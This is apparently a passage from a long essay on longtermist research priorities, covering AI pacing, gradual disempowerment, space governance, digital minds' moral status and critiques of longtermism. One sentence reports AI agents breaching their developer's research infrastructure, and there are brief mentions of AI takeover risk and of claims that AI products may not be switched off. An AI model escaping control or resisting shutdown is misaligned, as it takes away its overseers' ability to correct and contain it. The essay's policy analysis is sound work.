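Even excellent evidence would not solve the political problem. Torges notes that commanders welcome protection against hackers, because it secures their own control, but resist rules that let others check their orders. For example, American missile crews need two people to carry out a nuclear launch, yet the president can order one without anyone's agreement. A useful study would therefore also identify who could impose the rule on a reluctant commander. A legislature that pays for the machines could impose it before approving the first large purchase.

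### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot operate without people. AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

A bank might replace its loan officers with AI because its competitors have done so. Its managers could not follow thousands of decisions an hour, so they might leave strategy to AI as well. With wages making up a smaller share of income, the government would need its voters less. AI systems might also write most of the news that voters use to judge their government. Each change would make the others harder to resist, even if no AI system wanted power.

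People might not let this happen. They would still have votes, many would own shares, and their AI advisers, if aligned, could warn them. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that a firm or country that holds back may lose to one that doesn't, so everyone might see the danger and still be unable to stop. This reply is convincing for rival states but weaker for companies within one country, because a government can bind all of them at once, provided it acts while voters still have influence over it.

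Kulveit and his co-authors want researchers to measure how much influence people have over the economy, culture and the state. Economists could track the share of taxes that comes from wages, for example, and auditors could sample companies' decisions to see how many a human manager could still reverse. Oil-rich countries offer some historical evidence of what happens when governments need little from most workers. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less accountable. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. But Norway still needs teachers, soldiers and engineers, so it is only a partial guide to an economy that doesn't need human workers.

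### Who may claim resources in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, but states disagree about whether a company may keep what it mines there. US law has allowed this since 2015. In November 2026 the US communications regulator authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites into orbit by 2040, according to *The Orbital Enclosure*, a Common Dreams opinion piece that condemns the decision.

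Longtermists worry that an early lead in space could become permanent. Some orbits receive five to seven times as much usable sunlight per square metre as the Earth's surface, and industry in space could eventually outgrow industry on Earth. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) estimate that if one country occupied the best orbits and lunar sites, others would have to spend $49–73 billion more for a comparable presence, only 5–7 per cent on top of the $1 trillion they would be spending anyway.

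Force would be more effective. Satellites armed with interceptors could destroy rockets as they took off, and a system covering today's launch sites would cost roughly $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States may be able to build one. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a podcast episode, discusses why SpaceX's Starship could give the country about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. In September 2026 the US government admitted for the first time that it keeps weapons in orbit, as Salter (2026) recounts in *The tragedy of the orbital commons*.

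Rivals would resist being shut out. They could launch many rockets at once, attack the satellites or threaten war on Earth. Stone and colleagues therefore give only about a 5 per cent chance that locking others out would let one country dominate everyone else. They give about an 85 per cent chance that the leader would gain a large advantage that a well-resourced rival could still overcome.

A country strong enough to close off space could ignore any treaty against doing so. That is a good reason to negotiate before any country is that strong, and to study rules that others could enforce, such as limits on interceptors, which inspectors could count. The estimates also suggest that lawyers should begin with interceptors rather than lunar sites, which have already attracted plenty of legal argument. Losing lunar sites would raise a rival's costs by a few per cent at most, whereas interceptors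 could stop it from launching at all.

### What people may owe to digital minds

A company that can run one AI system can usually run a million copies. If the systems can suffer, it could cause an enormous amount of suffering without anyone noticing, but if they can't, laws that protect them would make people give up a great deal for no benefit. Giving the systems political rights would also be difficult, because anyone with enough chips could create millions of voters overnight. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021).

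Either mistake could be hard to correct. If an economy depended on unpaid digital workers, their powerful owners would have a reason to deny that the workers matter, much as slaveholders did. Once digital voters were a majority, humans couldn't take the vote away from them by democratic means.

Many people think the subject is premature. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives little credence to the idea that AI is nearly conscious, and says discussing machine preferences distracts from how people will use AI as a tool. The evidence is poor. A language model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it could describe pain convincingly without feeling any. Companies could also exploit public sympathy, for instance by claiming that nobody may switch off their products.

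The moral status of AI systems matters even while it is uncertain. If there is a 1 per cent chance that AI systems matter as much as people, ten billion copies have the same expected importance as 100 million people. Readers who distrust arguments from small probabilities have reason to distrust this one too, but modest precautions don't depend on it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, a measure with almost no downside if the models feel nothing.

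Some research can begin without solving the problem of consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that scientific theories link to consciousness, such as a central workspace that shares information across the system. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Developers can check their own systems for these features, although the method is only as reliable as the theories behind it.

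Lawyers could study which protections are easy to withdraw. A ban on training methods that resemble torture can lapse after ten years, but property is harder to take back. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that letting AI systems own property and make contracts would give them a reason to cooperate with people. These rights could also speed up the loss of human influence that Kulveit and his co-authors fear, since systems that work faster and never die might come to own most things. Nobody needs to decide yet whether AI systems should vote, and a constitution could require a long delay before any change to who can vote.

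### Slowing or pacing AI

Nearly all of these questions would be easier with more time. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears.

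Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made his own three-part proposal in September: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually global coordination. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned of people losing control of AI and of one person or company gaining too much power. President Trump opposed slowing AI down because he thought the United States must not lose its lead over China.

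Paul Christiano helped invent the training of models on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November, in lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thought they should probably slow down now.

These people know the systems well, so their worry is informative. But no company wants to slow down first. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

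In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose requiring every company to disclose how it uses its computing power and to devote no more than 15 per cent of it to research that makes AI more capable. An independent auditor would check compliance. They estimate that the rule would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if it started in January 2027. They don't think a year is enough, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic audit, though they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

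How much the United States would risk by adopting such a rule depends largely on its lead over China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than having models that are a few months ahead. He estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese competitor does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. If so, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, and the American company could cut its research computing to 29 per cent of the present level and still keep pace. It could then use the freed computing power for customers and safety.

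Larsen and Dean's cap would use up that margin. In their example, a company devotes 64 per cent of its computing power to making AI more capable. Cutting this to 15 per cent would leave it with 23 per cent of the computing power it had used for this work, so on Parrack's figures it would be about a tenth slower than a Chinese competitor that changed nothing.

If the United States slowed its AI development, China would probably slow down too, since Chinese companies learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. It concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it. Estimates of the American computing advantage vary. Rodriguez, in *China’s AI runs on American chips*,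 puts it at 16 to 1, which would mean that a slowdown threatens the American lead less than Parrack suggests.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If any lead seems too small, measuring the lead more accurately won't help. Researchers could ask officials to commit to a figure in advance and explain it.

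It is also unclear whether a large lead makes restraint easier. Anthropic argues for keeping a lead over China because the Chinese Communist Party could use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule, though restrictions on Chinese companies also help Anthropic's business. A commentary published by LawAI suggests that racing is less attractive when the two countries are level. If winning is worth 1 and losing −1, a country with a 90 per cent chance of winning expects to gain 0.8 from the race, while one with an even chance expects to gain nothing. The second country has more reason to sign an agreement, but it may also be too afraid of losing to trust one.

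A formal US–China treaty on AI looks unlikely soon. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI calls it a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to want an immediate deal after a deadly AI accident, but warns that nobody could yet verify one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the downsides, but they want governments to prepare for it. Their full report for the Institute for Progress recommends using the existing US–China talks on AI to develop joint guidelines and ways to verify them.

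The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. In Gan's scenario, slowing down made catastrophe more likely if safety research achieved nothing. A study of which safety work, treaties and laws people could finish in one extra year would therefore help governments decide whether to delay.

### Future generations and the danger of permanent guardians

Future generations would have to live with a permanent mistake, but they cannot vote on it. Several countries have tried to give them a representative. Israel's parliament set up a commissioner for future generations in 2001, who could comment on bills, but it never replaced him after his term ended in 2006. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016. The first one opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, although ministers also objected to the cost.

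Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed stronger versions in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), including a legislative chamber of randomly chosen citizens to protect future people. Random selection would at least make it hard for a party to capture the chamber. But people living in 2500 can't tell a representative what they want or remove one who misjudges their interests, and someone claiming to act for trillions of them could justify almost anything. Cluelessness makes this worse because such claims are hard to disprove. Researchers could compare decisions made with and without a commissioner to see whether commissioners change anything beyond the ordinary environmental policies they tend to favour.

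A body powerful enough to prevent catastrophes could itself become dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that if some future invention made mass destruction easy, civilisation might survive only with very effective policing and global governance. He acknowledged that these powers could also support a permanent tyranny. For example, an agency that could shut down any data centre in the world could shut down all but its own, and whoever controlled the agency would then control the only advanced AI.

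Suppose such an agency would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent but create a 2 per cent risk of permanent dictatorship. Accepting the agency would then make sense only if the dictatorship would be less than two and a half times as bad as extinction. These figures are invented and real ones would be very uncertain, so it makes more sense to look for ways to get most of the safety while giving the agency less power.

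Fist and colleagues want governments to avoid creating any regulator that somebody could easily use to concentrate power in a few companies. One way is to divide the work. Auditors could publish their findings but not order a shutdown, which could require approval from courts in several countries. Governments could also set up the agency for five years and require each parliament to renew it. Companies might then wait for it to expire, as the Israeli parliament did with its commissioner, so researchers would need to find out which powers must last and which can safely lapse.

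## Whether these priorities need longtermism, and who should set them

If a parliament had to renew a safety agency every five years, it would need to explain the cost to voters, most of whom have probably never heard of longtermism. If the agency's only purpose were to protect the trillions of people who might live later, voters who don't share that concern could reasonably refuse to pay for it. The same is true of much of the research that longtermists want governments to fund.

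### The case from people now alive

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They rely on cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

Shulman and Thornley begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. They count only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

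They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, a network that monitors water for new pathogens, more inspections of nuclear sites and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, and with a discount of 7 per cent a year, the benefit is

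181,500 × $7 million / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

About 80 per cent of this would go to Americans alive today, so the package passes the test even if only their benefits are counted. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that figure and less cautious values for a life and the discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

They defend the 0.1 points only as a low bar that the package could plausibly clear. To cover its cost, the package has to lower the risk by about 0.062 points, or a thirtieth of the 1.85 per cent. If the true risk were 2 per cent a century instead of 17, the package would have to remove nearly a third of it. The argument therefore depends on catastrophes being fairly likely, though not on a vast future.

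The case for these priorities without longtermism is most secure for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost. There is no comparable record for AI, but the AI part of the package would cost only up to $10 billion. On the same cautious figures, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

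The dollar value placed on a life can also determine the result. In 2004, the American judge Richard Posner made a similar calculation for a particle collider that some people feared might destroy the world. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces to a value of only $50,000 per life. At that value, Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion would shrink to less than $5 billion. Posner's value was so low because he based it on what people pay to avoid very unlikely deaths. Shulman and Thornley's package would lower each American's risk by about half of 1 in 10,000 a year. That is close to the changes in risk from which agencies usually calculate the value of a life, so the higher value seems right here.

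Shulman and Thornley also think longtermists should want governments to do only what this test justifies. A government that put the far future first might build sealed underground colonies and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them, and voters would remove it. They argue that a policy based on the test would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures pass the test and further measures partly address the same risks. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. Halving the chance of escape lowers the total risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Also halving the chance of catastrophe after an escape removes only another 0.25 percentage points.

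This is plausible for pandemics, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk would remain. They also compare the two policies only by how much they reduce existential risk. A government could fund every measure that passes and still do nothing about the quality of the future, which MacAskill considers about as important as survival.

### Which questions need the far future

| Question | Reason to study it if only people alive today count | What the far future adds |
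|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment? | A failure could kill them | Later generations would never exist |
| How can officials detect a new pathogen early? | They could catch it | An engineered one might end civilisation |
| Who may command automated soldiers? | They could live under a dictator | The dictatorship might never end |
| Who will own the machines if wages collapse? | Most of them depend on wages | The first owners' heirs might stay in control |
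| Could people in a refuge rebuild civilisation? | Very little, since a refuge holds few people | Nearly all of the value |
| How should states divide other star systems? | Almost none | Nearly all of the value |

The case for studying the rights of digital minds need not rest on either longtermism or concern for people now alive. Someone who cares about every being that can suffer, but not about the distant future, has a reason to study them if such minds may exist soon. Space governance raises both near-term and longtermist questions. Satellites that can shoot down rockets would threaten people now alive, while the ownership of other galaxies would not affect them.

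Refuges are an example of what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which hardly benefit the present generation. They want governments to spend only as much on these goods as citizens are willing to pay. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

Most of the urgent questions about AI are therefore still urgent without longtermism, but their answers may be different. For example, a delay in AI matters much more to a dying patient than to a longtermist, so both could fund the same alignment study and then disagree about what to do with the result.

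### AI as a normal technology

Some critics think longtermists have the facts about AI wrong. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that its effects will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. As the journalist Derek Thompson points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), they don't mean that AI is unimportant.

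Narayanan, in a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the invention of a method from the products that use it and from people's adoption of those products. Before a model that reads X-rays well can change a hospital, a company has to build a product around it, regulators have to approve the product and radiologists have to reorganise their work. Each step has its own pace, so Narayanan expects the effects of AI to unfold over decades.

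If he is right, researchers can put off studying the economics of an intelligence explosion and should instead study why hospitals and schools adopt AI badly or late. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, and to prepare for catastrophes by building resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society.

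The evidence on adoption is mixed. The publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan's favourite example, Sam Altman's admission that fewer than 1 per cent of free ChatGPT users and 7 per cent of paying ones used its more advanced models on a given day. But Altman gave those figures in August 2025 to show how fast they were changing. Within days of releasing GPT-5, which chose a model for the user, he reported that the shares had risen to 7 and 24 per cent. Adoption had been slow until this one product change sped it up. Firms have moved less quickly, judging by the survey of executives described earlier.

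Inside AI companies, where an explosion would start, adoption has been much faster, as OpenAI's heavy use of agents shows. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan did not expect even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI, to be an exception to the usual patterns. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He also explains why that possibility doesn't worry him much. Still, the condition matters because such a discontinuity is the event that longtermists most want to study.

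The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can control it without aligning it, and that governments should give low priority to risks because they are speculative. The 2026 breach of OpenAI's research infrastructure by its own agents somewhat supports the reply on control. It shows that a leading company can temporarily lose control of its systems, but not that it would fail to regain control of more capable ones.

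Slow adoption by firms wouldn't slow misuse, since a criminal with a capable model doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, notes that tasks that need a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She wants governments to use the time in between, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build defences. Research on resilience is therefore a good choice for people on both sides of the debate over whether AI is a normal technology. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that it is should discount the value of studying an intelligence explosion by 70 per cent. The remaining value could still exceed that of another study of adoption, because so many economists already work on adoption.

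### Present harms and the ideals behind AGI

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to the ideals as well as the forecasts. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements look forward to beings who surpass present humans, through enhancement, machine intelligence or the settlement of space. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces the paper.

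Gebru and Torres make a historical argument and a practical one. The historical argument is that several early transhumanists supported eugenics, and that Bostrom's 2002 paper on extinction scenarios listed "dysgenic" pressures, the idea that less intelligent people might have more children, as a danger. Bostrom thought other developments would make this danger irrelevant long before it mattered. The practical argument is that companies excuse harm to people today, such as biased software and badly paid data work, by promising a utopia or protection from extinction. Gebru and Torres would rather have researchers build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly, than try to build one system that does everything.

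Longtermists can reply that an idea's history doesn't show whether it is true, and that many of them reject eugenics. They can also point to Shulman and Thornley, whose argument doesn't depend on benefits to posthumans or even to our grandchildren. But these replies don't answer the practical objection. Fear of badly made AI helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, partly in exchange for a board seat for Karnofsky. If that money sped up the race to AGI, longtermists helped create a danger they wanted to prevent.

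In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that distant dangers distract people from present ones by showing headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence about the public's concern, but it doesn't show whether funders and politicians, who have fixed budgets and limited time, neglect present harms as a result. Comparing grants for work on distant and present dangers before and after 2022, when interest in AI risk rose sharply, would test that better.

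### Tiny chances of vast value

Even someone who accepts the longtermists' facts and ideals may distrust calculations in which small chances of enormous benefits determine what to do. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) observe that all the recent defences of longtermism appeal to the astronomical scale of the future.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. If losing the wallet is as bad as losing one happy day, Pascal should hand it over as long as the story has more than one chance in 10¹⁸ of being true. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to follow such calculations wherever they lead.

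*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats the ruin of humanity as an infinite harm, so no finite benefit can justify any risk of it, however small. But building advanced AI and banning it both carry some chance of ruin, so on this view both are infinitely bad and the principle gives no reason to prefer either.

The obvious remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, but a threshold makes more sense when it applies to what a whole group can achieve rather than to each member's contribution. Suppose 10,000 researchers working together would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, an average of one in a million each. If each of them ignored chances below 1 in 100,000, all of them would stop, and the entire reduction would be lost.

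Defenders of the arithmetic have another argument, from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021). It seems reasonable to accept a 1 per cent lower chance of a prize if the prize becomes ten billion times as good. But someone who makes that trade 2,300 times in a row exchanges a guaranteed benefit for one chance in 11 billion of an unimaginably large one. To avoid this, she has to refuse one of the trades, although each looks excellent on its own. Every solution to this puzzle has some strange results.

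Some longtermist priorities don't depend on solving the problem of tiny probabilities. A 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century would not be tiny, and people take precautions against much smaller risks. The argument for a priority involves tiny probabilities when it depends on the future lasting for millions of centuries or filling the galaxy, as in Tarsney's model. Someone who distrusts such probabilities can still study alignment, but has much less reason to study the ownership of distant stars.

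### Dividing effort among moral views

A funder who is unsure about longtermism could give each moral view a probability and choose the option with the highest expected moral value. Suppose she gives longtermism 10 per cent and a view that counts only living people 90 per cent. If a project is worth a million units under longtermism and a hospital is worth one unit under the other view, the project's expected value is 100,000 units and the hospital's is 0.9. Cremer and Kemp point out that these methods usually let total utilitarianism outweigh everything else once the future population is large. This brings back the problem of fanaticism, because a moral view the funder thinks unlikely can decide her choice if the values it assigns are large enough.

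Instead, the funder could divide her budget according to how likely she thinks each view is. With $100 million, the project would get $10 million and living people $90 million, however large longtermists say the stakes are. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long divided its money among several "worldviews" for similar reasons. Supporters of the two views could also trade. For example, those who prioritize living people might pay for better air filters while longtermists pay for refuges, and the filters would serve both groups' goals.

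The shares depend on how she counts the views. If she splits concern for living people into one view about health and another about liberty, and gives each its own share, she may end up giving longtermism less without having learned anything. Some views also differ less in practice than they do in theory. Suppose someone judges the world by its average welfare, and *N* beings with average welfare *a* exist whatever people do. Adding *n* beings with welfare *w* changes the average by

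n(w − a) / (N + n).

As long as *n* is much smaller than *N*, doubling the number of beings added about doubles the effect, much as it does for someone who adds up welfare. Tarsney and Thomas argue that *N* may be large enough for this to matter in practice, since it includes all the animals that have ever lived. A funder who splits a budget between the two views may therefore be paying for the same projects twice.

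Dividing effort among several priorities suits a foundation better than a scholar. A student who spends one day a week on each of five subjects will probably master none of them. She could instead choose one question that is reasonably important on most of the views she takes seriously, such as how to detect a pathogen early, and leave it to the field as a whole to divide effort among the priorities.

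### Who defines and funds the research

If the balance depends on the whole field, it matters who belongs to it and who funds it. Cremer and Kemp were criticising their own field in their paper, first posted in December 2021, when Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Cremer and Kemp argue that a small group has written its values into the definition of the subject. Under Bostrom's definition, a future in which people live fairly and sustainably on Earth for a billion years, without much new technology, is an existential catastrophe like extinction, though many people would call it a success. The group's moral views are unusual even among philosophers, fewer than a quarter of whom identified as consequentialists in a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite. They accept that unusual views may be correct, but think it is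 risky to rely on one when the decisions affect everybody. They therefore want researchers to study the likelihood of extinction separately from the questions of how bad it would be and what kind of future people should want.

This criticism seems right about "existential risk", since nobody can measure a loss of potential without deciding what potential is worth having. It applies less to extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid. Cremer and Kemp also complained that the field favoured research on safe AI over stopping or delaying AI. That has since changed, as Amodei, Christiano and others now propose slowing AI development.

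The money comes from very few people. Open Philanthropy gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By December 2021 it had granted $196 million for work on AI risks, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other global catastrophic risks, according to Cremer and Kemp's count from its database. It had also given $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy helped to found the Global Priorities Institute, whose page for Shulman and Thornley's paper lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

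Some funders have invested in AI companies too. In 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Kemp's centre, led Anthropic's first large investment round, and Moskovitz took part. Several people who wrote the agendas have since joined AI companies. Dafoe went to Google DeepMind. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Korinek was working there while on leave when he helped organise the "We Must Act Now" statement.

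None of this makes their arguments wrong, and people inside companies know things that outsiders can't. But an AI company benefits if researchers conclude that AI will be enormously powerful and that careful companies should build it first, and it loses if they conclude that nobody should build it. These incentives could bias researchers, so there is reason to check the first two conclusions with particular care when the author owns shares in such a company, and to give extra weight to an employee who argues for a cap on his employer's research.

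### Outside review, plural funding and public deliberation

Disclosure is easy, but readers learn from it only that a problem may exist. A funder could do more by paying critics to review a research agenda before adopting it. Historians might question whether the institutions it describes could last, and disaster researchers might notice that it lists hazards without examining what makes societies vulnerable to them, which is one of Cremer and Kemp's complaints. The funder could then publish the reviews and any changes it made, so that outsiders could tell whether the review was only for show.

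More funders would also help if they are independent. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for AI safety research in 2023, but Open Philanthropy was its partner. Governments also have their own interests. A ministry of defence is unlikely to pay for research on how a head of government could use automated soldiers to seize power, so that question may always need private money.

Cremer and Kemp's main remedy is democracy, with assemblies of ordinary citizens discussing which futures people prefer and approving policies that would reduce risk. They expect more diverse groups to make fewer mistakes, and they doubt that such a group would ever agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a slightly better chance of a galactic civilisation. The evidence that diverse groups solve problems better comes partly from simulations, and choosing research topics may be quite different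 from solving the simulated problems. Assemblies can also have little effect. In 2020, an assembly of 150 French citizens proposed 149 climate measures, but the government later weakened or dropped many of them.

Citizens' conclusions may depend on what organisers tell them first. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Longtermists might say that people agree with them after thinking about the matter, while critics might say that the wording of the questions led people to that answer.

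An assembly is therefore better suited to deciding how much risk or delay people would accept than to judging whether a technical question is answerable. Its organisers could also test the effect of the briefing by choosing two groups by lot, letting longtermists brief one and their critics brief the other, and then bringing the groups together to hear both sides. If the groups chose similar priorities before they met, funders could be fairly confident that the priorities didn't come from the briefing. If the groups still disagreed after meeting, funders would have a good reason to divide the money.
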